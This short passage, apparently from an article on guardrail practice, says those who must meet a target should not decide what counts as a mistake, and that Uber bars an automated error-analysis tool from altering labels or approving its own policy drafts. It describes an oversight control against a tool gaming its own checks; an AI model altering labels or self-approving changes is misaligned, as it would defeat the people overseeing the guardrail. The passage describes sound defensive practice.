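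It also helps if the people who have to meet a target don't decide what counts as a mistake. Uber also applies this rule to an automated tool that analyzes the guardrail's errors and drafts policy changes. The tool can't alter the labels or approve its own drafts.
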